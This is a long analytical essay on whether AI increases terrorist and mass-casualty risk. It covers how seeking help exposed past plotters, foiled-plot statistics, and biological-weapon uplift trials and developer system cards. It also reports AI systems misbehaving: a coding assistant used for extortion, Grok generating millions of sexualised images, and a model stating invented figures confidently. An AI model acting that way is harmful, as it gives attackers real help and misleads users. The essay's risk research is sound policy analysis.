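AI has already made hacking and fraud much easier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding assistant to break into at least 17 organisations, steal their data and write the ransom demands. The company thought this would previously have taken a team. It also described a man with little apparent skill who used its model to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. In January 2026 the research firm Chainalysis reported that cryptocurrency scams with a traceable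 link to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Bigger gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools, which could explain part of the difference.

Fake sexual images have multiplied even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X could get its chatbot, Grok, to alter a photograph of almost anyone by typing a short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Making such pictures used to take some skill with editing software, and most of the people who asked Grok for them would probably never have made them that way.

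In both fields, then, lowering the skill required led to more offences, not just different ones. But mass murder differs from both because far fewer people have the motive and lack only the skill. Suppose one in 100 adults would make a fake nude of someone they knew if it took a minute, and one in 50 million intends to commit mass murder. A country of 50 million adults would then have 500,000 potential offenders of the first kind and one of the second, so making both tasks easy for everyone could add far more offenders of the first kind.

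A fraudster who fails can try again the next day, and one who succeeds can fund more attempts, so criminals soon find out what AI is good for. A mass killer usually gets one chance, earns nothing from it and risks his life. Software and pictures also cost almost nothing to copy, whereas a weapon needs materials and has to work in the real world.

Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, finds that organised criminals adopted generative AI faster than terrorists and to clearer effect, although many of the tools are free and easy for both to use. Even for propaganda, terrorists' use has been patchy. AI content featured in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and figures in the first five months of 2025. Wells suggests that terrorists may be satisfied with the methods they have. CSIS researchers think AI will help terrorist groups partly through fraud,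 since many need money more urgently than exotic weapons.

These crimes overlap somewhat with violence. Europol describes a loose online network called The Com, whose members variously hack companies, blackmail girls into sexual acts and self-harm, and carry out stabbings and murders. Many want status more than money or political change. People in such circles might take a tool first used for blackmail and later use it in a violent plan, though Europol does not report that this has happened with AI.

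### What to look for

An easier method raises the number of attacks when many people want the result, effort is stopping them, and nothing they already have would do as well. Suicide by coal gas, hijackings to Cuba and fake nudes all met these conditions. When people already have other ways to get what they want, an easier method mostly changes the form of the attack, as Enders and Sandler's theory predicts. Someone who wants to kill dozens of people can already use guns, vehicles or simple bombs, so AI would be more likely to change the choice of weapon or the death toll than the number of attackers.

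Like the man who wanted to go to Havana, anyone who wants to kill millions has no such alternative, so a workable biological weapon might bring in new attackers.

To find out what AI is doing, analysts would need more than a count of attacks.

| | New people attack | The same people switch | The same people kill more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, including failed and foiled ones | Rises | Stays level | Stays level |
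| Share of attempts using each method | The easier method gains, and the others keep their numbers | The easier method gains, and the others lose numbers | Stays level |
| Deaths per attempt | May go either way | Changes if the new method is more or less deadly | Rises |
| Attackers' histories | Little sign of earlier plans | Earlier plans for another method | Similar plans to those of past attackers |

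Attackers' histories would be the most useful of these but are the hardest to get. Court files and seized devices sometimes show whether a plotter first considered another weapon and why he dropped it. A count of plotters who used a chatbot would be much less useful. As Wells points out, hundreds of millions of people now use these systems, many of them in place of a search engine, so more plotters will use them too, whether or not it makes them more dangerous. It would be fairer to compare plotters' use of AI with that of other people their age, and then compare how successful plotters were with and without it.

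Totals can also mislead. Europol's two previous reports counted 120 attacks in the EU in 2023 and 58 in 2024, a fall of more than half. Chatbots were spreading at the time, but the fall has no obvious connection to AI. Separatists carried out most of the 2023 attacks, many of them arson against property in Corsica.

The small number of attacks also makes an increase hard to detect. If Europe averages 45 attacks a year and they occur independently, chance alone will often move the yearly count by six or seven. Only a rise of about 30 percent, to 58 or more, would stand out in a single year, and because attackers imitate each other, the real threshold is higher. Attacks with chemical or biological weapons are so rare that even a doubling could go unnoticed for years. Failed and abandoned plots are more common than completed attacks, so they are likely to provide the first usable evidence.

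## How seeking help exposed plotters

According to the fourth explanation, lack of skill protected society partly because it forced plotters to reveal themselves. Someone planning an attack with a kitchen knife doesn't have to tell anyone, but someone who wants a bomb or a poison and doesn't know how to make it has to find a person who does, and that person may call the police or already be working for them.

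Plotters who turn to accomplices, teachers, suppliers or online contacts for skill or materials risk exposure. A plotter who lacks the skill must take that risk or give up the attack. An AI tutor would spare him this choice, unless the company running it noticed what he was asking.

### Whom plotters approach

Accomplices share the work and the danger, but any of them may lose heart, boast, or turn out to be an informant. Police who are already watching one of them will soon find the others.

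A terrorist might learn skills from instructors at a training camp, experienced bomb-makers abroad or scientists. Few people both have such skills and would teach them to a terrorist, so intelligence agencies try to identify these people and watch who contacts them.

Suppliers usually know nothing about the plot. They see only an order that doesn't fit the customer, such as a private person asking for something that normally goes to laboratories.

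Confidants are the friends, relatives and strangers online whom a plotter tells about his plans without needing practical help. He may want approval, admiration or relief. Researchers use "leakage" for any disclosure of plans or intent, to anyone, before an attack. Much leakage doesn't come from a lack of skill, so a plotter with a perfect technical adviser might still talk.

### Three plots that failed

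Najibullah Zazi drove an airport shuttle in Denver. In 2008 he and two former schoolmates went to Pakistan, where al-Qaeda trained them, and they later agreed to bomb the New York subway. Zazi came home with notes on explosives but could not get them to work. In September 2009 he sent a contact several messages asking for help, each more urgent than the last, according to prosecutors' court filings. The National Security Agency intercepted his request because it was monitoring an email address used by an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, a US government privacy watchdog later reported. The FBI followed Zazi to New York, where he realised he was under surveillance and abandoned the attack. He pleaded guilty the next year.

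Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas who had studied chemical engineering, had no known accomplices and got his instructions from the internet. On 1 February 2011 a chemical company in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order he had placed, and a freight company also raised concerns. Agents searched his flat and found other materials for a bomb, along with a journal in which he described years of planning. A jury convicted him in 2012, and he received a life sentence.

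In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases and alerted the authorities. He had already made a small amount of ricin. His online contact with jihadists left another trace. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020, and his wife to eight.

Only Zazi gave himself away because he lacked skill. Experienced bomb-makers had taught him in person, which few plotters get, but he still needed someone to tell him what he was doing wrong. An AI tutor without safeguards could have told him. Aldawsari and Sief Allah H. found instructions without a teacher, but buying materials exposed them. Even with better advice, they would still have had to buy some materials from a supplier.

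### How the American authorities found plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed count of first clues. It covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, across every ideology but excluding small attacks on property. The plotters carried out 18 of the plots, and the authorities stopped the other 68, or about 80 percent. The table shows what first brought those 68 to official attention.

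| First clue | Plots |
|---|---|
| Links to known terrorists, or evidence from earlier terrorist acts | 17 |
| A plotter asked an undercover agent or informant to take part | 12 |
| A member of the public reported a specific plot | 12 |
| Police were investigating an apparently unrelated crime | 12 |
| Suspicious behaviour, including two cases of paramilitary training | 10 |
| A plotter looked for partners online | 3 |
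| A plotter threatened the target directly | 2 |

Help-seeking clearly accounts for 17 of these 68 cases, or a quarter: the 12 approaches to agents and informants, the three online searches for partners, and the two cases of training. It may also explain some of the public tips and some of the links to known terrorists, for instance when a plotter tried to recruit a friend who then called the police. If it explained all of them, the total would be 46, or about two thirds, so the true share is between a quarter and two thirds.

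Even the lower figure includes cases where plotters sought something other than skill. In Strom and colleagues' example of an approach to an informant, a man asks a supposed fellow extremist to help him get explosives. Only the two training cases were plainly attempts to learn something.

A stockpile of weapons or materials was never the first clue to any of the 68 plots, and Strom and colleagues could not explain why. Searches prompted by another clue often uncovered one. Aldawsari's arrest in 2011 shows that a supplier can provide the first clue, but suppliers' suspicions seem to have mattered less than one might expect, at least in the decade of the 68 plots.

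*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) similarly argues that most plots fail because the authorities get very precise information about a particular group's plan, usually through ordinary domestic police and security work. This contradicts the common belief that brilliant analysts piece together faint clues. Strom and colleagues found only three plots in which links to other investigations or to intelligence files prompted a full investigation. Zazi's case is an exception to Dahl's pattern, since it began with the interception of foreign communications.

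Lone actors were harder to stop than groups, carrying out nearly 30 percent of their plots compared with 16 percent. The help-seeking explanation predicts this difference, because a person with no accomplices has fewer people who can betray him. But the difference could also reflect their methods. A man who uses a gun he already owns gives the police little time to stop him, as well as few contacts to watch.

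Strom and colleagues also found more than 135 attacks on property, such as arson and vandalism, by animal rights and environmental groups. The authorities had foiled none of them. Police give such crimes a lower priority, which must explain some of this, but the attacks also needed hardly any outside help.

### What other people knew about lone actors

People who attack alone often tell others beforehand. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 people in the United States and Europe who carried out or planned terrorism alone. In 79 percent of cases, others knew of the person's extremist beliefs. In 64 percent, friends or relatives knew the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 percent somebody knew details of the preparations.

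In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018), Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues looked more closely at 55 cases, most of them from the same list. They found that 62 percent of these people had been in contact with other radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 31 percent had at some time belonged to or taken part in such a group. Fewer are known to have had practical help. Someone helped 16 percent with planning, for instance by suggesting targets, and 29 percent with preparation, sometimes by advising on how to make explosives or other weapons.

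*Scattered Attacks*, a later article on the same question, also describes most lone actors as not that alone, and adds that their attacks tend to cluster in time and place.

The order of events in the 55 cases matters most for the argument about AI. On average, people first joined a radical circle, then began to express their convictions and later their intentions, and only then started most of their preparations. Someone who talks before trying to build anything is not doing so because he is stuck on a technical problem. Schuurman and colleagues warn that their dates are often rough, but the pattern suggests that much leakage would continue even if every plotter had an expert adviser.

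These percentages vary widely with the definition and the sample. Schuurman and colleagues report that 86 percent of their cases had told others of their radical convictions, but 26 percent had disclosed a specific plan. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) found that only 46 percent of the lone actors it studied had leaked extreme views or intentions. The gap between 86 and 46 percent may come partly from how Schuurman and colleagues chose their cases. They ranked the earlier list by how much was known about each person's preparations and took the best-documented ones, and people who talk leave more to document.

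RUSI also found that friends or relatives were the audience for 45 percent of the leakage by religiously inspired lone actors, but for only 18 percent of the leakage by right-wing ones.

### Attacks and foiled plots in 2025

The most recent figures suggest that the authorities now stop a smaller share of plots than Strom and colleagues found. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) lists 39 attacks, which killed 50 people, and 35 disrupted plots, so the authorities stopped about 47 percent. For the European Union, Europol counts 22 completed attacks, which killed six people, 20 foiled attacks and three failed ones, so 44 percent were foiled.

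| | Period | Completed or attempted | Foiled | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Strom and colleagues) | 1999–2009 | 18 | 68 | 79% |
| United States (Zoschak and Keneally) | 2025 | 39 | 35 | 47% |
| European Union (Europol) | 2025 | 25 | 20 | 44% |

The three counts use different rules, so the table does not prove a decline. Zoschak and Keneally include attacks over personal grievances and many with no clear motive. They left out between 100 and 500 school threats because they knew too little about them, though some may have been real plots that police stopped. Europol follows each country's legal definition of terrorism and includes attacks on buildings.

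Choice of method probably explains part of the difference. Firearms featured in 69 percent of the American cases and explosives in 23 percent. In Europe, lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with bladed weapons, which nobody needs to be taught to use. European police foiled 15 of 24 jihadist attacks but none of the 12 by left-wing extremists and anarchists, who mostly damaged buildings and vehicles. Like the American animal rights groups, these plotters needed little help and were hard to catch in advance, although police may also have watched them less closely.

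Some plotters now disclose their plans to gain status. Zoschak and Keneally describe a 14-year-old accused of planning a mass shooting who had told members of 764 about it. 764 is an online network that encourages violence for its own sake and often demands it of people who want to join. If the accusation is right, he was looking for an audience and did not need instruction.

Looking for information can also give plotters away, even if they bring no one else into the plot. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure, and Europol reports that their internet searches for instructions led to their detection. Plotters who turn to AI may leave a similar trace, though a company would have to look for it.

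### Plotters who never talked

Studying only foiled plots can exaggerate how often plotters talk, because the police may catch most of those who talk and few of those who stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 plotters talk, and that the police stop 80 percent of the talkers and 20 percent of the others. They would stop 50 plotters, 40 of whom had talked. An analyst who studied only those 50 would conclude that four out of five plotters talk, when only half do.

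Studying only completed attacks creates the opposite problem. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that several widely used public databases of terrorism leave out foiled attacks. A researcher who relied on them would see a disproportionate share of plotters who sought no help, and could miss how often seeking help exposed a plot.

A fair test would compare plotters who talked with those who did not, among both foiled and completed plots, but there is little such evidence. US court records on 31 people who planned or supported attacks inspired by the Islamic State between 2014 and early 2019 allow a rough comparison. Two of the 26 who had disclosed their support, intentions or plans went on to start an attack, compared with three of the five who had disclosed nothing. The difference is large, but five people are too few to support a firm estimate, and the records cover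 only people who ended up in court.

Schuurman and colleagues note that the minority of lone actors who are careful, such as Breivik and Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous. Kaczynski taught himself to build bombs over several years, so he never risked exposure by asking for technical help. His wish to be heard eventually exposed him, when his brother recognised the ideas and phrases in the long essay Kaczynski had newspapers publish.

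No dataset can count the people who considered an attack, saw no safe way to get help and gave up, because they were never arrested and never attacked anyone. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that plots which ended on their own are probably under-reported. If there were many such people, the need to seek help protected society far more than the number of foiled plots implies, mostly by deterring those who were afraid to ask. Aum Shinrikyo showed similar caution when it gave its germ programme to a trusted virus specialist rather than look for a bacteriologist outside the group.

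### Informants who supplied the help

Asking for help is dangerous because anyone who offers it may be an undercover agent or informant. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, the plotters approached one. The role of agents and informants has since grown, at least in cases involving the Islamic State. Court records on 31 people show that 22 had dealt with someone working undercover for the FBI. Typically the person first expressed support for the group and later discussed plans or asked for weapons.

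In a sting, the government may provide the help without which the suspect would have stayed harmless. In 2009 an FBI informant recruited four men in Newburgh, New York, for a plot to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft, promised them money and supplied fake weapons. The judge who sentenced them in 2011 said that only the government could have made a terrorist of their leader, James Cromitie. She still had to impose 25-year sentences, but later ordered the men's early release. Cromitie would probably not have joined any plot if nobody had approached him.

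*40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2011) credits American counter-terrorism with the absence of another large attack. Carafano and Zuckerman worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had campaigned against complacency about terrorism. Dahl reports that organisations that follow terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated its claims of foiling numerous plots. Both views can be partly right, because the same list can include Zazi, who was close to an attack with real explosives, and men who would never have obtained any.

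Stings show that some people with intent, or something close to it, lack skill and materials and will ask strangers for them, but not how many would otherwise have found someone who could actually teach them. A suspect who spends months waiting for an informant to deliver a bomb may lack initiative as well as knowledge.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Disclosure protects people only if whoever hears of the plan reports it and the authorities respond. Friends or relatives knew of the intent in nearly two thirds of the cases that Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied, yet many of the plotters still attacked. In an interview with NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, Horgan said that friends, relatives and co-workers know something in 80 percent of lone-actor cases. He called the bystander effect, people's tendency to leave action to others, a major problem. A relative may also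 think the person is only talking, which is usually true, since far more people make threats than carry them out.

Reporting a plotter does not always stop the attack. Strom and colleagues found that the authorities had an earlier clue in seven of the 18 plots that went ahead. In December 2009 a young Nigerian tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had told American officials about his son's extremist views and disappearance, but nobody put the son on the list that would have flagged him, and he boarded the plane. The bomb failed to explode. Nearly half of the 55 lone actors in Schuurman and colleagues' sample came into contact with the authorities while planning, often over unrelated crimes, and 27 percent were under suspicion of terrorism at the time. About three quarters of the 55 carried out an attack.

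Seeking help therefore weakens a plot but doesn't reliably end it. Exposure is most likely when the plotter approaches an informant, as in many of the American cases, or a business with a clear reason to be suspicious and someone to call, and least likely when the only people who know are friends who don't believe what they hear.

### What an AI tutor would remove

Whether AI weakens this protection depends on why the plotter made contact.

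| What the plotter wanted | Who could learn of the plot | Would an AI tutor remove the need for contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, or help with a step that had failed | A teacher, or an agency watching the teacher | Largely |
| A specialist to do part of the work | An accomplice | In part: advice can replace the specialist's knowledge but not his hands |
| Materials, equipment or weapons | A supplier, a delivery company or an informant | No |
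| Partners, approval or encouragement | Fellow extremists, some of them informants | Mostly not |
| Attention, or someone to talk to | Friends, relatives or strangers online | Mostly not, though some might confide in the AI instead |

Zazi's messages belong in the first row, and Aldawsari's order and the Cologne purchases belong in the third. Most of what lone actors told friends and strangers belongs in the last two rows.

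An AI tutor would remove only a small part of the risk of exposure for people plotting ordinary bombings and shootings. Not all of the 17 plots in *Building on Clues* that clearly involved help-seeking were about missing skill, but even if they had been, three quarters of the foiled plots would still have produced their first clue in some other way. The share exposed by requests for instruction could be higher, because some of the public tips and links to known terrorists may have begun with such requests, but many of those plotters would also have left other clues.

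That evidence comes overwhelmingly from conventional plots. Only seven of the 86 involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which take far more skill. Someone who wanted to make a contagious disease might need to consult many people, and each would be another chance of discovery. If each contact independently carries a chance q of exposing the plot, the share of plotters who stay hidden through k contacts is

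$$E = (1 - q)^k$$

The figures below assume that each contact carries a 10 percent chance of exposure. The numbers of contacts are also invented.

| | Contacts for skill | Other contacts | Share who stay hidden | Share who stay hidden if AI replaces the contacts for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple bomb | 1 | 3 | 66% | 73% |
| A difficult weapon | 10 | 5 | 21% | 59% |

AI barely changes a plotter's chance of staying hidden when building the simple bomb, but nearly triples it for the difficult weapon. It therefore most weakens the protection that help-seeking provides against the attacks that could do the most harm. The five other contacts would still expose about four plotters in ten if suppliers and acquaintances reported what they noticed.

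A threefold rise is still small compared with what AI could do by supplying the skill itself. The calculation covers only plotters who were willing to approach 15 people. With AI, someone who would never have risked asking anyone could begin, and the police would have no failed approach to an informant to lead them to him.

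## How much of the missing skill AI supplies

To find out how much skill an AI system adds, researchers give the same task to people who have the system and people who don't, then compare the results. They call the difference uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI instead of other sources such as the internet. They often express it as a ratio:

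$$U = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{internet}}}$$

Each p is the share of a group's members who succeed. If AI raised each plotter's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, any one of them would still almost certainly fail, but the same number of plotters would carry out three times as many successful attacks on average.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every test of how much AI helps uses a substitute task. Knowledge tests ask a model questions with known answers. They can be run quickly on each new model, but a good score doesn't show that a beginner would think of the right question or could act on the answer. In planning exercises, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. The grade can cover the whole plot, but it is a guess, because nobody carries out the plan. Only laboratory trials test hands-on skill. Participants work openly in a stocked laboratory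 with harmless material, so these trials leave out buying supplies, hiding the work and using the result.

### Planning with early chatbots

In 2023, non-scientists in a class at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots about possible pandemic agents. Chan and colleagues credit this exercise with first raising the question of whether chatbots help non-experts. But no group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise couldn't show what the chatbots added.

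*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND trial that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 64 percent of such trials. The models dated from summer 2023, and a trial with 15 teams is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 100 participants and found at most a mild benefit from its model GPT-4, and that benefit was not significant either.

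### Models against virologists

By 2025 models had outscored specialists on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The best model scored 43.8 percent and virologists 22.1 percent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, about the same as teams of leading virologists.

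The virologists' score looks worse than it is. Each question listed several statements, and the virologists had to pick out every true one. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to work without the colleagues they would ask in a laboratory.

In a trial Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out after its tests that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training. It therefore released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

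That decision was a precaution, and the trial behind it was weak evidence. Earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In Anthropic's trial of its previous model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A plan can also score higher because it is more complete and still not work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees who had never worked at a bench tried a standard exercise with bacteria. The paper defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. The pilot had only ten participants, too few to measure how much AI helps, but it could show how to run such a trial.

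The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

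The participants received no training apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. They were given a list of goals, an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
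| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. The AI group did worse on it by only one person. The ratio of the AI group's success to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

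Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of five tasks, including two simpler measuring tasks, in a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible size of the effect. Their best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they didn't plan it in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

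Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. They had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, overestimating both what novices could do and what AI would add. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

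Bad advice from the models held participants back, as did their own lack of manual skill. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." SecureBio and RAND later examined participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent bad advice, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If so, a more accurate model could help novices more, even if their manual skill stayed the same.

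Many participants also used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and heavy users were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't.

A determined plotter might do better than these volunteers, since he could study at home and spend longer than eight weeks. But he would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the separate tasks into one process, none of which the trial required. Nobody knows whether his advantages would outweigh these added difficulties.

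### The same generation of models on paper

AI helped novices far more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had provided comparison scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

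Both this trial and the laboratory trial used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models can't explain why uplift was about three times as large on the written tests. The comparison is rough because answering a question correctly is a different kind of success from keeping cells alive, ten people did most of the shorter written tests, and some participants had experience testing language models. Still, we would expect such a gap if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than practical ability.

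The user was sometimes the limiting factor on written tests too. Novices with AI scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, well below what models have scored alone. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. As models do more of a task without supervision, users' mistakes should matter less for work done on a computer.

In one of the largest planning exercises so far, which Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, 527 people with little training in the relevant science drew up plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some used only the internet, and others made a plan with the internet and improved it the next day with the model. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones had AI help.

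Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant. The same score had to meet both conditions for new plans and again for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

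In biology, graders judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19 percent of cases, but the more sceptical panel put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent. Expert-level explanations evidently did not give most people a convincing plan. Such a strict standard can miss a moderate effect, so the model may still have helped.

### What developers say about their own models

Developers assess the risks of their own models. They usually design the tests and interpret the results, and they have an interest in releasing the models. Unlike academic researchers, they also have to decide what precautions to take before the evidence is conclusive.

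In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report from June 2026, Anthropic assesses known and novel chemical and biological weapons separately. A model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop one.

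Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 crosses CB-1, and treats it as though it does. It concludes that the model does not cross CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of developing a new biological weapon. However, the model was poor at coming up with open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors.

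The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using AI and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

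Every pair had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly. The graders also used their own judgement to estimate the time saved. But the exercise suggests that AI can help a trained scientist work well outside their specialty, and six teams are enough to justify testing that properly.

Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block some biology requests or send them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the successor says that the public version, Fable 5.1, also has extra safeguards for biology.

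OpenAI's 2025 framework draws a similar line. It rates a model "High" if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model would help a novice do severe harm. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year.

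### How modest help adds up

The laboratory trial and the developers' warnings are easier to reconcile given their dates. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and others followed before the results appeared in February 2026, so the estimate of 1.42 describes models that were already out of date. METR's author proposes running such trials every six months, but this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

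Even an accurate measure of how much AI helps with one task would not show how much it helps with an attack, which requires many tasks in a row. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, which gives a less than 1 percent chance of completing all seven. Olvera argues that the odds would remain extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps.

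The table extends this example with two invented kinds of AI help. It assumes that the steps are independent.

| | Chance of completing all seven steps | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: 50% at every step | 0.8% | |
| AI raises three steps to 90% | 4.6% | About 6 times |
| AI raises every step by a factor of 1.42, to 71% | 9.1% | About 12 times |

Olvera is right that a single plotter would probably still fail in all three cases. For society, though, the relative change matters more. If the number of attempts stayed the same, a modest benefit at every step would multiply successful attacks by about 12. Help with only a few steps has a limited effect because the others remain as hard as before. Even if AI made three of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could rise no more than eightfold.

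No direct evidence shows that uplift compounds like this in a laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' model, the ratio for the core tasks is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), no higher than the ratio for a typical task. People who get through the early steps may also be more capable in general, which would make their later chances better than those assumed in the table, with or without AI.

### Whether novices or trained people gain more

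Novices have the most to gain on written tests because they start with little skill. Trials with trained people suggest that trained people are better at turning AI's help into a workable result. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for people with doctorates and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped people more when they had more expertise and were better at getting answers from it.

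Part of the reason is that novices struggle to recognise bad advice. Anthropic's testers found that invented figures in Mythos 5's answers were worded as confidently as figures it had looked up, and the only way to tell them apart was to work them out again.

The laboratory trial can't show whether trained people gain more from AI, because nearly everyone in it had little experience of biology. Earlier experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells. METR's author wants trials with experts to begin now, although he expects them to be harder to run, partly because success at original research is hard to define.

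Chan and colleagues add that governments and similarly well-equipped groups may gain the least in relative terms because they already have specialists, but that even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and ten trained people attempt an attack, and that AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed but the trained people only three times as likely.

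| | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 trained people | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The novices get the larger uplift, but the trained people account for three quarters of the expected successes with AI and most of the increase. Here, a lack of skill still stops nearly all the novices. This barrier weakens mainly for people who were already close to having the skill, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field.

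That changes if AI becomes good enough to take a novice through the practical work. In the example, novices would overtake the trained people once each novice's chance of success passed 3 in 10,000. No trial could measure a rate that low directly, so researchers would have to infer it from how often novices complete the separate steps. This makes better evidence about ordinary laboratory tasks very important.

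## Attackers who used AI in 2025 and 2026, and who noticed

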